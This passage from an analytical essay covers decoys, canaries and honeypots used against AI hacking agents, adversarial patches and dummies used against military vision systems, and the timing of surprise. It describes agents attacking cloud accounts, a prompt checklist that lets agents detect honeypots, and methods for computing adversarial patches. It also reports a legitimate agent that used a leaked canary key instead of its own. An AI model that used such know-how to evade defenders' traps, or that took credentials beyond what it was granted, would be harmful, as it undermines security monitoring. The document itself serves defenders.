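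The bet was also sensible, because a mark on a questionnaire had no consequences. hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, a security blog post, that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory, and that the questions covered only the scouting stage of an attack. The models therefore could not set off an alarm or run out of budget.

In the original *Honeyquest*, bait drew people's attention away from real weaknesses and made them about 22 percent less likely to find one. The models in the study showed no such effect, probably because a model that can mark every promising line has no reason to choose between them. The company advises defenders to stop relying on decoys for misdirection, but in live tests where agents had a limited number of actions, fake machines did draw them away from real targets.

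Horizon3.ai also concluded that more capable models were no better at resisting bait. This was true across the whole group, but two families improved between versions. Claude Opus took 92 percent of the bait in version 4.6, 77 percent in 4.7 and 73 percent in 4.8, and GPT went from 82 percent in version 5.4 to 72 percent in 5.5. Kimi's rate rose from 61 percent for K2 Thinking to 92 percent for K2.5. Even the model that took the least bait took far more than people did.

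### Agents that can act

Agents with tools take less bait than they do on the questionnaire, but they still take a lot. *AgentLSD* (2026) had agents solve hacking challenges in environments that contained decoys, and counted any request to a decoy as taking the bait. GPT-OSS 120B had marked 79 percent of the bait on the questionnaire, and with tools it took the bait in 47 percent of runs.

| Model | Runs in which it touched a decoy | Solved the challenge after touching one | Solved it without touching one |
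|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek touched decoys most often, but this did not hurt its performance. It spent about four steps on them before moving on, while GPT-OSS spent about 14. The decoys may not have caused all of GPT-OSS's failures, since a stuck agent probably tries more things, including decoys. The researchers' reading of the records suggests that the DeepSeek and Gemma agents often recognized the deception. These decoys were useless for stopping DeepSeek, but they would have worked as alarms in more than half of its runs.

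Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, published in November 2026, covers 59 runs of a modified version of the ARTEX attack framework in a copy of a company's cloud account. The agents touched a canary in every run, a higher rate than in a smaller environment with fewer decoys.

| Model running in ARTEX | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached an objective |
|---|---|---|
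| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 |

All 59 runs also contained Tracebit's nine traps, some of which may have steered agents toward the canaries. Astra, the model that had coped best with those traps in Tracebit's October tests, took three times as long as any other model to touch a canary. If later models take even longer, the alarm may still go off but leave defenders less time to respond.

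A canary also makes an attack easier to notice, even though ordinary monitoring may already have recorded it. Tracebit relays a case from Google's incident responders in which an ARTEX agent generated 240 log entries while trying to get from a database to control of the server. Someone has to find those entries among everything else logged that hour and work out which ones matter. A canary produces a single alert that identifies the account responsible.

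### Agents that expect a trap

The Tularosa study tested what happens when human attackers know that a network may contain decoys. It divided 130 professional red-teamers, people who attack networks with the owner's permission, into four groups based on whether the network contained decoys and whether the researchers warned them of possible deception. According to *Rouxii*'s summary, warned participants made less progress and spent more effort, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys.

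In June 2026, Tracebit repeated the idea with AI agents, running ten models through 951 attacks on a cloud account, according to Brucato (2026) in *Webinar*. Agents that gained administrator rights took 14 minutes on average. A canary had already raised an alarm in 95.9 percent of those runs, typically eight minutes before the agent's first critical action. Tracebit also found that telling an agent it might face deception made it significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes.

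This is hard to reconcile with the questionnaire, where models that suspected a trap mostly went ahead. hrbrmstr calls it the most practically interesting conflict in the Horizon3.ai study, which recommends further work to find the cause. It could be the environment, the prompt or the kind of decoy. A likely cause is the difference in consequences. On the questionnaire, a suspicious model loses nothing by attacking the line anyway. In a live account, a warned agent may avoid credentials that look too convenient, and some of those are real.

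Tracebit acknowledges that defenders do not write attackers' prompts, so they cannot deliver the warning directly. They can instead place reasons for suspicion in the environment, as Tracebit did with a fake security report that labeled real targets as canaries. OpenAI recommended something similar at the Black Hat security conference, when it discussed how its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tracebit quotes OpenAI as arguing that an agent has to hesitate when it cannot tell whether a credential is real or will trigger an alert, and that "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker".

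A warning may lead an agent to stay away from everything suspicious, in which case it steals less but also sets off fewer alarms.

### Decoys that everybody copies

The main evidence that alarms could stop working comes from Rouxii, the agent with a list of signs that reveal common honeypots. It ran twelve rounds of attacks on eleven network setups with each of three reasoning models, producing 1,544 attack reports. Half of the comparison used an ordinary prompt without the list, with everything else the same. The list raised correct identification from 19 to 97 percent overall, and from 11 to 97 percent on imitations of industrial control equipment.

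The agent without the list encountered the signs about as often as the other agent did, but it did not recognize them as signs of deception. Any attacker can therefore fix a failure to notice honeypots of this kind by adding a few paragraphs to a prompt, without training a new model.

Caution also had little downside, since the agent mistook the real service in the test for a honeypot only 0.7 percent of the time. Suppose an attacker faces 100 machines, 20 of them honeypots. (*Rouxii* cites a census suggesting that about one in five industrial systems visible on the internet is a honeypot or otherwise abnormal.) An agent that detects 19 percent of honeypots would still have about 16 among the 96 or so machines it thought were real. An agent that detects 97 percent would have fewer than one among about 80.

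The 97 percent applies to a few open-source honeypots whose signs researchers had already published. The same sign gives away every copy, so a honeypot becomes easier to recognize as more people install it. Its maintainers can remove the sign from new versions, but owners often do not update. One internet-wide survey found 7,605 honeypots of nine types, 27 percent of which had not been updated for more than two and a half years. As with the old SA-2 radars, a repair is available but many units lack it. An attacker who recognizes a honeypot can do more than avoid it. *Rouxii* also describes ways to disrupt some of these honeypots or corrupt the information they collect. The flaws were reported to the maintainers.

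Attackers have no published list of signs for recognizing a decoy built for one network. AgentSnare's generated decoys absorbed about as much effort from Rouxii as from an unwarned agent. Attackers can still spot a custom decoy that doesn't fit its surroundings, and Tracebit warns that AI can sift through enough data to find an old canary that no longer matches its environment.

### How many decoys it takes

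An agent that identifies a decoy still has to avoid it, and the alarm depends on the avoiding. Suppose an agent avoids each decoy it meets with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it avoids all of n decoys is qⁿ, so the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − qⁿ

If an agent avoided 97 percent of decoys, the probability that at least one of five decoys would raise an alarm is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would take 76 decoys, the smallest number n for which 0.97ⁿ is at most 0.1.

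Rouxii's 97 percent is only an identification rate, however. An agent may identify a decoy and touch it anyway, as many models did on the questionnaire, or touch it in order to identify it. The table keeps identification at 97 percent, assumes the agent touches every decoy it doesn't recognize, and varies the share of recognized decoys it leaves alone.

| Recognized decoys the agent leaves alone | q | Chance of an alarm from five decoys | Decoys needed for a 90% chance |
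|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.97 | 14% | 76 |
| Four in five | 0.78 | 72% | 10 |
| One in five, as on the questionnaire | 0.19 | over 99% | 2 |

An agent that still touches one in five of the decoys it recognizes is much easier to catch than one that avoids every decoy it recognizes. Attackers can try to reduce these mistakes with better prompts or with software that blocks actions against suspected decoys, so the last row describes careless attackers better than skilled ones.

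The formula's weakest assumption is that the decoys are independent. If all 76 are copies of one product, an agent that recognizes one will probably recognize the rest, and the chance of an alarm stays close to 3 percent however many there are. Five decoys of different kinds, each of which the agent avoids 80 percent of the time, would raise an alarm 67 percent of the time. It would take 37 decoys that the agent avoids 97 percent of the time to match that, even if they were independent. The formula also counts only the decoys the agent meets. Ghifiardi's first agent met none, because it already had a working route.

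Some attacking agents already weigh these risks. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, built an agent that chooses among 20 vulnerable machines, eight of them honeypots, on a limited budget. It gives each machine a score b between 0 and 1 for how genuine it looks, and ranks it by

r = bV − (1 − b)P

where V is the severity of the machine's weakness, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the penalty for entering a honeypot. Later adjustments account for the money already spent on a machine. The ranking is positive when b is greater than P/(V + P). Xie and colleagues set P at 0.438, based on what a simpler attacker lost to honeypots. For a weakness with a severity of 0.98, the agent then needs a score of only 0.31 to find a machine worth attacking, though a separate rule rejects anything below 0.5.

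The penalty P covers only wasted effort, because the model assumes that the defender watches but does not respond. If entering a honeypot meant losing access to the whole network, the attacker should set P much higher. At P = 10, the required score is 0.91, and an agent that strict would skip many real machines. A defender who responds quickly to alarms therefore makes the same decoys more harmful to the attacker.

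Xie and colleagues' agent checks whether a machine is a decoy from outside and again after breaking in. The second check keeps it from wasting more effort on a decoy, but the break-in has already set off the alarm. Even the first check sends traffic to the honeypot. On the open internet, that traffic is of little use to a defender because automated scanners probe every public address, but inside a company's network, a single unexplained connection is worth investigating.

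Tracebit, which concedes its own bias, argues that attackers cannot escape this problem entirely, because an agent in an unfamiliar network has to follow promising leads to find a way forward. The argument is sound for a credential, which the agent has to try, but weaker for a fake server, which the agent may be able to judge from a distance or may not need at all. The argument therefore applies to decoys that look like something the agent needs at that point in the attack.

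### Legitimate agents that take the bait

A canary is a reliable alarm only if only attackers use it. Companies now run their own AI agents, which also read whatever they come across. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions. It opened the page containing the canary, used that apparently leaked key instead of its own, and lost its access. In another trial, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the canary and didn't use it.

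We can't estimate a false-alarm rate from two cases, but even a low rate would matter. Suppose a company's own agents run 200 sessions a day, and one session in 200 uses a canary. That is one false alarm a day, or about 30 a month. If the company suffers one real intrusion a month, only about one alarm in 31 is real, and staff will soon learn to ignore them all, even though the canary still works as designed.

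Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a canary as strong evidence but not proof, and responding with a measure that can be reversed. The test system blocked the client for 15 minutes. A company can also limit which credentials its agents can use. This should be easier than teaching them to recognize bait, because the company controls the software around them. Both approaches require knowing which agent made the request. Ghifiardi's agents carried signed identities. Without those, a company may block several users who share one network address.

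### Making the agent supply evidence

An alarm exposes an intruder but reveals little about what kind it is. Earlier honeypots for AI agents relied on prompt injection, which models increasingly resist. The traps in *Say Shibboleth* instead require an agent to give information to get something it wants. The name comes from a story in the Book of Judges in which a person's pronunciation of a word revealed who they were.

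In one trap, a fake server holds deployment keys. Before releasing them, it requires the agent to name the model it is running on and to write a short record explaining each request. Real systems often require such records, so the demand looks ordinary. The agent only has to do what any client would do to get the keys, so the trap can work even if the agent never mistakes data for an instruction.

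The researchers measure how much a requirement reveals by comparing what different attackers enter. Let c and c′ be two attacking setups, each a particular model inside a particular program, and let g be the requirement. Its discriminative power is

δ(g) = average over pairs c ≠ c′ of TV(g(c), g(c′))

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when two setups produce the same entries with the same frequencies and 1 when their entries never overlap. Asking for a page address scores close to 0, since nearly everyone types the same thing. Asking for a paragraph of explanation scores much higher, because models differ in wording, order and the details they include.

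The system first checks whether the agent has named a plausible model. If it has not, a classifier compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. This identified the right model out of 15 candidates 90 to 92 percent of the time on two traps, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. The researchers also identified which of four programs was running the model in 92 percent of runs, partly from details such as how long the program waits for a slow reply.

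The researchers then told six models to give a false name. The names became unreliable, as expected, but the models' writing still helped to identify them.

An alarm could be more useful if it identified the attacking model. Different passages set off the safeguards of different models, so the defender could serve one that sets off the attacking model's safeguards. Knowing the model would also help link attacks that use the same setup.

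Identifying which model wrote an entry will take more upkeep than requiring the entry. The classifier can only choose among models it has samples of, so it will mistake a new model for an old one until somebody collects the new model's writing. An attacker could also have a second model rewrite every entry, which would probably be an easy way to blur the evidence. The requirement does not depend on the agent making a mistake. The agent has to write something to get the keys, and if it refuses, it gives up keys that it cannot be sure are fake.

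## Camouflage and decoys against machine vision in war

Some armies also add patterns or objects to real vehicles so that a weapon's vision software fails to recognize them, and others put out dummies for the software to identify as real targets. A pattern works only while the software keeps making a particular mistake, but a good dummy resembles the real thing, so it can mislead any observer that judges by appearance, including a person.

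### How a weapon recognizes its target

A missile with an image-matching seeker carries a stored picture of its target. Near the end of the flight, its camera takes a new picture, often in infrared, and a computer finds the place in it that best matches the stored one. If the match is good enough, the missile steers there. Russia painted large parts of its Black Sea warships dark around the time Ukraine began using the Storm Shadow missile. The War Zone, a military news site, thought Russia was trying to disrupt this matching by breaking up the ships' outlines.

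An object detector is a neural network trained on many labeled images to recognize kinds of objects, such as vehicles or people. Given a new image, it outputs boxes, each with a label and a score for how likely the box is to contain that object. Software then discards boxes that score below a threshold. Attack drones can use such software for the last part of a flight, when jamming has cut the link to the pilot.

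The threshold makes the deceiver's job easier, because a pattern only has to lower the detector's score for a truck below it, not make the detector classify the truck as something else. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) illustrates three successful attacks in which a printed pattern lowered the scores for vehicles from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49, and the software no longer reported them.

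### How a deceiver computes a patch

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that lowers a detector's score for whatever carries it. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, computed theirs from aerial photographs of cars and a copy of the detector. Their program pasted a pattern into a photograph, ran the detector and calculated how a slight change to each pixel of the pattern would change the score. It then adjusted all the pixels slightly to lower the score, and repeated the process. It also resized, rotated, brightened and darkened the pattern at random so that the result would not depend on one viewpoint.

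For a pattern P, the program tried to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(P) = max S + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

Max S is the highest object score in the photograph. NPS, the non-printability score, rises when the pattern uses colors a printer cannot reproduce. TV, the total variation, rises with the color differences between neighboring pixels, so it favors smooth patterns. In one series of tests, patches worked less well with too little or too much weight on smoothness. They lowered the detector's scores by 33 percent with no weight, by 81 percent with a weight of 1, and by 47 percent with a weight of 40, which made the patches almost uniform in color.

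An army rarely has a copy of the enemy's detector, but it can train a substitute and hope that patterns that fool the substitute also fool the detector. The RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a small image classifier. Attacks computed with full knowledge of the classifier cut its accuracy from 73 percent to 8 percent. Attacks computed on a substitute with a different design and different training pictures still cut it to 18 percent. However, these attacks altered pixels all over the image, which an army could not do to the enemy's camera feed without access to the enemy's computers.

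### Patches outdoors

The RAND researchers also attached printed patches to a Jeep and had a drone film it from heights of up to 400 feet (122 meters). They had full knowledge of the three target detection models. Patches inserted digitally into the images reduced detection nearly to zero, but the printed patches stopped working above about 100 feet (30 meters) because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimated that hiding something from an aircraft's camera at operational distances would take patches at least the size of football fields.

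They also argued that even a nearly perfect patch would not hide a moving vehicle on video. If a patch fools the detector in 99 percent of frames, at 30 frames a second the detector still finds the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough to track it. This calculation treats frames as independent, but neighboring frames look almost the same, so a real detector could miss the vehicle for much longer and then find it several times in a row.

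*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) still cites the study for the view that attacks devised in laboratories may fail in real conditions. Newer experiments have mostly produced similar findings about distance and identified the cause more precisely. Shrestha and colleagues simulated a two-meter-wide decal on top of a vehicle and counted how often a model that had detected the vehicle without the decal failed to detect it with the decal. The table gives the results for a camera looking almost straight down.

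| Height of the camera | Vehicles lost because of the decal |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 69% |
| 30 to 40 m | 18% |
| 40 to 50 m | 7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 4% |

The decal's pattern was 256 colored squares across. When each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimeters, the whole decal is only about 36 pixels wide, so each pixel spans about seven squares and blends them, and the fine detail disappears. A sharper camera would pick up the pattern from farther away, a rare case where a better sensor is easier to fool. Because a patch is very unlikely to work at every size, Zhang and colleagues recommended that the observer run the detector on enlarged and reduced copies of each image, which requires only extra computing.

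The camera's angle mattered about as much as its height. Across all heights, the decal hid 29 percent of vehicles from a camera within 10 degrees of vertical, 4 percent at 40 to 50 degrees, and none beyond 60 degrees. Time of day made less difference, with rates between 11 and 17 percent.

The pattern works only at close range, so it would affect an attack drone very late in its approach. A drone diving at 100 kilometers an hour covers the last 30 meters in about a second. Even if its software lost the target then, the drone would probably hit close to where it was heading.

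A patch also has to work in every picture the camera might take. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 images, and every pattern hid the vehicle. A single pattern meant for every vehicle and viewpoint hid it in only 10 of the 24. Paint cannot change between frames the way a fake machine in a computer network can change its contents in response to an intruder's actions.

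They also printed a decal and photographed it on toy-sized metal vehicles, at distances scaled to match the simulated heights. It failed in all 21 usable pairs of pictures. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their simulation predicted a success rate of only about 12 percent, and at that rate all 21 would fail about 7 percent of the time.

Woo and Lee got the best result for the deceiver in physical tests. They put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from about 40 meters up. The detector's average score fell to between 20 and 34 percent of its value for the bare car. At that level, a car that normally scored 0.9 would score about 0.3 or less, and the detector would miss it. From a drone at about 60 meters, the score fell to 21 percent of normal for a car in the shade, but only to 51 and 75 percent in two tests in the sun. At 75 percent,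 a score of 0.9 becomes 0.68, and most detectors would still report the car. Sunlight may not explain the gap, because the tests used several cars, and from 40 meters up sun and shade made little difference.

The same experiment shows why software tests are a poor guide to results in the field. Strips of pattern laid on the ground around the car worked best in software, lowering scores by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for the roof patch. Outdoors the strips worked less well than the patch, probably because small placement errors and changes of viewpoint matter more when the pattern is not attached to the car. Simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light reduced the roof patch's effect from 73 to 64 percent, and training the patch with such weather made it less effective.

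Part of the effect comes from covering some of the vehicle, whatever the pattern. In Woo and Lee's software tests, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, from 56 percent to 20 percent, and the computed pattern cut it to 6 percent. Their outdoor tests compared patched cars only with bare ones, so they don't show how much the computed pattern added. Shrestha and colleagues found that between half and nine-tenths of their decals' success against detectors came from putting any object of that size on the vehicle.

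### A different model or a second sensor

A soldier wearing a camouflage pattern does not know which detector a drone is running. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a pattern for a shirt and trousers, tested in simulation on eight detectors. The version computed against Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from that detector 93 percent of the time, from YOLOv9 56 percent and from YOLOv3 40 percent. The version computed against YOLOv8 hid the wearer from that detector 67 percent of the time, but from YOLOv9 only 14 percent. Two older patterns by other researchers almost never hid the wearer from YOLOv9.

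Yan and colleagues also printed the clothes, used a drone to film a person wearing them, and reported strong results outdoors. But the simulated camera they used in training was never angled down more than 18 degrees, so the pattern may work less well against a drone that is nearly overhead. Other wearable patches have been tested under even easier conditions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its patch worked best with the camera 1 to 1.5 meters from the wearer, which is closer than a drone needs to be.

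A pattern that exists only in visible color usually fails against an infrared camera. Detectors that use both visible and infrared cameras also assume that an object appears in nearly the same place in both images. To exploit this assumption, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, combined a patch that looks like rust or dried mud with a small shift of the object's position in the infrared image, at most 12 to 48 pixels depending on the object's size. The detector often could not combine the evidence from the two images because it appeared in different places.

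The researchers shifted the object on a computer by erasing it from the infrared image and pasting it back slightly to one side. To do the same in the field, a crew would have to hide its vehicle's heat and place a heat decoy next to it.

### Tires on bombers

Some field cases are better documented than others, and evidence that an army used a measure does not show that it worked.

| Measure | Evidence of use | Evidence of effect | How it works |
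|---|---|---|---|
| Tires on bombers | satellite images | a US official's general statement | upsets vision software |
| Marines evading a robot | one person's account | the same account | avoids what the software learned |
| Mannequins and mock-ups | photographs and video | none published | copies the target's appearance |
| Decoy drones | widespread reporting | prices, but no count of missiles drawn | copies the target's radar echo |

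On August 28, 2023, a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tires on its wings and fuselage. A year later, DroneXL (2024) relayed a Barents Observer report of up to 20 tires on each wing of Tu-95s at Olenya, in the Arctic. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tires on the wings, many computer vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats this as confirmation of the site's theory that the tires are meant to confuse such seekers. Its *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* adds that the tires might also break up the aircraft's infrared image.

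Moore's statement is good evidence of the tires' purpose, though it comes from an American official and not from Russia. It does little to show whether the tires saved any aircraft, and nobody has published a count of drones or missiles that missed a tire-covered bomber. The practice spread from one base to another, which suggests that Russian commanders found it worth continuing, but they had little reason to stop because old tires cost so little.

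Retraining is also easy for Ukraine. The tires are visible from space, so Ukraine does not have to work out why its weapons are missing their targets. It can add satellite pictures of tire-covered aircraft to the training set or paste tires into its existing pictures. For an image-matching missile, it can load a newer photograph. Zhang and colleagues estimated that developing such a change takes days to weeks and sending it out as a software update takes hours. Xataka On points out that Russia could then switch to another object. Both sides can adapt easily, so each would probably gain only brief advantages.

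The RAND study measured one such repair, retraining a detector to cope with metal corner reflectors, which show up as bright spots in radar images. In a simulation, foot-wide reflectors placed on top of military vehicles cut the detector's average precision from 57 percent to 32 percent. Retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56 percent. A reflector large enough to drown out the whole vehicle would probably still hide it, because retraining could not recover the vehicle's echo.

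Russia has also painted equipment in stripes to confuse Ukrainian drones. Chapple's *"Zebra" Camouflage*, a Ukrainian-language article for Radio Svoboda, quotes the view that a drone will be less effective if its database contains nothing like the pattern. If so, the stripes will stop working once someone adds them to the database.

### The Marines and the robot

In *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the best-known story of troops fooling a vision system. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had built a robot to detect people approaching a squad. According to Business Insider, its engineers spent six days training it with a team of Marines, who then devised a game to test it. They put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard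 box, giggling all the way, and another walked up holding branches from a fir tree.

HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* explains that the software had learned to detect people walking, and notes that the excerpt names Scharre's informant only as "Phil". The many retellings all go back to this one account, which includes no score for the robot and no description of its model. The story is plausible, because detectors often fail on things that look unlike their training pictures, but it cannot show how often such tricks work or whether they would work on a 2026 detector.

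The Marines fooled the robot without access to its software and without computing anything. They had spent the week walking in front of it while the engineers trained it, so they did something other than walk. The engineers could easily fix each weakness, for example by filming people somersaulting for an afternoon, but the next team would think of another trick. The engineers could avoid this by having the robot report anything large that moves. It would then catch a Marine hiding under a box, as a human sentry would have done immediately, but it would also report every deer and windblown branch.

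### Dummies on the ground and in the air

Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported that Russian forces set up fake air-defense positions with mannequins along roads in occupied Ukraine in November 2026. Ukrainian National News described the positions as an attempt to distract drones with machine vision. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) covers inexpensive inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defense systems, some of them from China. There is good evidence that these dummies exist, although the mannequin photographs in at least two reports come from one Telegram channel, Exilenova+. None of the reports includes a count of the drones the dummies have drawn. Press coverage is also a biased sample, because a dummy usually makes the news after somebody has recognized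 it.

Retraining helps less against these dummies than against tires, because the dummies copy the shape of a target. The software has to learn some difference between the dummy and the real thing, and if the dummy is good, an ordinary camera may not show one at the distance where the drone has to choose. An infrared camera may show one, since a mannequin gives off no body heat. Dummy makers can respond by adding heaters, much as flare makers matched the temperature of an engine.

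A dummy may also reveal roughly where the real equipment is. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2026) describes clearly visible dummy launchers placed near real equipment that is much better hidden. This works while drone crews attack the first thing they see. Once they know the practice, a conspicuous launcher gives them a reason to search the area around it, just as clouds of Window showed German controllers where the bombers were.

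Other decoys copy signals that a camera cannot see. The Estonian company Clarum Electronic Systems has introduced a device that imitates the radio signals of the HIMARS rocket launcher (Safronov, 2026, *Mockingbird vs. Russian Intelligence*). No results from combat are public.

The largest use of decoys is in the air. Russia flies unarmed foam Gerbera and wooden Parodiya drones among its armed Shaheds. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, explains that both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which focuses radar waves and sends them back toward the radar, so the small drone returns an echo close to that of a Shahed. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in attacks on Ukraine.

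Maurin fought at Pokrovsk and later founded a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. In January 2025 he faked a radio call from a trench, and Russian soldiers came out to check it, which showed his unit who held the position. He saw this effect on people, but he presents the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal. He expects a system trained on confirmed examples to learn to label a known fake.

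### What a decoy costs and what it draws

Maurin puts the price of the Russian decoy drones below $10,000 and that of a Western interceptor missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. If a decoy costs D, the weapon it may draw costs W, and the chance that it draws one is p, the deceiver comes out ahead in money when

p · W > D

If a decoy costs $10,000 (D) and a missile costs $500,000 (W), decoys break even when only 2 percent of them draw a missile (p). They would therefore still be worth using if Ukrainian radar crews learned to recognize 95 percent of them, because the crews would spend an average of $25,000 on missiles for every $10,000 decoy. Holding fire on suspected decoys is also risky, because software that labels drones as decoys will sometimes mislabel an armed one.

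Ukraine's more effective response was to reduce W. Its Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, so Ukraine can send four at every decoy without spending more than Russia did on the decoy. This makes it much less important to tell decoys from armed drones. Decoys still take up crews' time and can draw interceptors away from armed drones, so comparing prices doesn't capture their full effect.

By the same calculation, ground dummies are less attractive against cheap weapons. A $5,000 mock-up that draws one $2,500 drone loses money unless it survives to draw others. It may still be worth having if it gives a real launcher time to fire and leave, which is why Maurin counts freedom of action as a separate measure of success.

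### More sensors or a human check

Zhang and colleagues argued that combining sensors would defeat most adversarial attacks, since a printed patch does nothing to a radar. This is a strong objection to patches and a weaker one to decoys, because no single rule for combining the sensors can favor the observer against both. Suppose a weapon has three sensors, and each misses a real target 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. If one detection is enough to identify a target, the weapon misses only 0.1 percent of real targets, but a decoy has to fool only one sensor. If all three sensors must agree, a decoy has to fool all of them, but the weapon misses about 27 percent of real targets.

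| The weapon attacks if the target shows up on | Real targets missed | Missed when camouflage defeats one sensor | Sensors a dummy has to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one sensor | 0.1% | 1% | 1 |
| two of the three | 2.8% | 19% | 2 |
| all three | 27% | 100% | 3 |

If any one of three sensors can identify a target on its own, camouflage is almost useless, but a dummy only has to fool one sensor. If all three sensors must agree, dummies are much harder to build, but camouflage against one sensor hides the target completely.

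It is also optimistic to assume that sensors fail independently. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and two of the three failed to identify a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. An unusual object can confuse several sensors at once, and a badly designed system for combining them can waste what they did detect. Each extra sensor also adds weight and cost to an attack drone, which usually flies only once.

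Tires on a wing would not fool a person looking at the picture, but in many systems people see only what the software reports. In RAND's scenario, AI searches the sensor data and analysts review its detections, so they never see a target whose camouflage prevents detection. They do see the dummies that the AI detects, and spend time reviewing them. Zhang and colleagues warn that enough false detections could force the analysts to ignore the system altogether.

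A pilot can check a drone's target only while the link to the drone works. A defender can therefore put a jammer beside an inflatable tank, so that the pilot loses the picture before the drone is close enough to show that the tank is fake.

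## When to use a defense that wears out, and what carries over to AI

Each use of a trick gives the other side a chance to learn it, so a deceiver may do better to save it until more is at stake. But a saved trick can lose its effect before it is used. Air forces weighed these two risks in the Second World War, and companies that set traps for hacking agents now face the same choice.

### Why both sides held back Window

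British and German scientists worked out early in the war that foil strips could swamp a radar, but for a long time neither air force dropped any. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, each side feared the other would copy the strips and use them in its own raids.

The question of when to use Window divided the RAF. In a memoir serialized in newspapers and digitized by the archive Papers Past, Winston Churchill recalled that the bomber crews wanted it at once to save their aircraft. Fighter Command, which defended Britain, wanted to keep Window secret until there was an antidote, because if Germany resumed the bombing of 1940 with Window, British fighters would be as helpless as the German ones. Churchill called the heads of both commands to a meeting on June 22, 1943, and the RAF used Window over Hamburg a month later.

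Smithsonian magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* credits the Allies' growing air superiority for the decision to use Window. Most of the German bomber force had left for the Soviet Union in 1941, so by then a German copy could do Britain much less harm. Churchill also guessed that the Germans must have thought of the strips themselves, in which case keeping them secret protected very little.

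Germany's caution hurt it more. *Düppel considerations*, a summary of a wartime German timeline (Düppel was the German name for the strips), records a conference on countering them on January 19, 1942, eighteen months before Hamburg. But Germany banned further work on the strips, which kept the secret from the engineers who could have developed a countermeasure. Once British bombers had dropped Window, Germany no longer had a secret to protect by waiting.

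The Americans guarded their version differently. The length of a strip shows which radar it is meant for, so Fred Whipple, the astronomer who developed the American chaff, worried that foil manufacturers would leak the length. One of his colleagues built a cutter so that the manufacturers did not have to cut the strips. Whipple's team also prepared an advanced form of chaff in case German engineers matched the Allies' progress in microwave radar, but the Germans were unable to do so.

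### A rule for when to stop waiting

In *The rational timing of surprise*, the political scientist Axelrod (1979) treated such cases as a single problem. Double agents, cracked codes, new weapons and sudden changes of routine can all achieve surprise, but using one usually risks revealing it, so its owner has to choose between using it now and saving it for a possibly more important occasion. He warned that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. He also warned that better technology for observing an opponent may increase the potential for deception, perhaps because people who see more also rely more on what they see.

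Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the argument to hacking tools that exploit unknown flaws in software. The owner of such a tool knows what is at stake today, s, but for later periods knows only how likely each level of stakes is. The owner picks a threshold T and uses the tool whenever s is at least T. Two probabilities describe the tool:

- S, its stealth, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the owner uses it now.
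- P, its persistence, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the owner does not use it.

If G(T) is the average gain when the owner does use the tool, and w is the discount on gains one period later, the tool's value V is

V = Pr(s ≥ T)·(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))·wPV

The first half covers periods when the owner uses the tool, and the second half covers periods of waiting. Solving for V gives

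V = Pr(s ≥ T)·G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)·w(P − S)]

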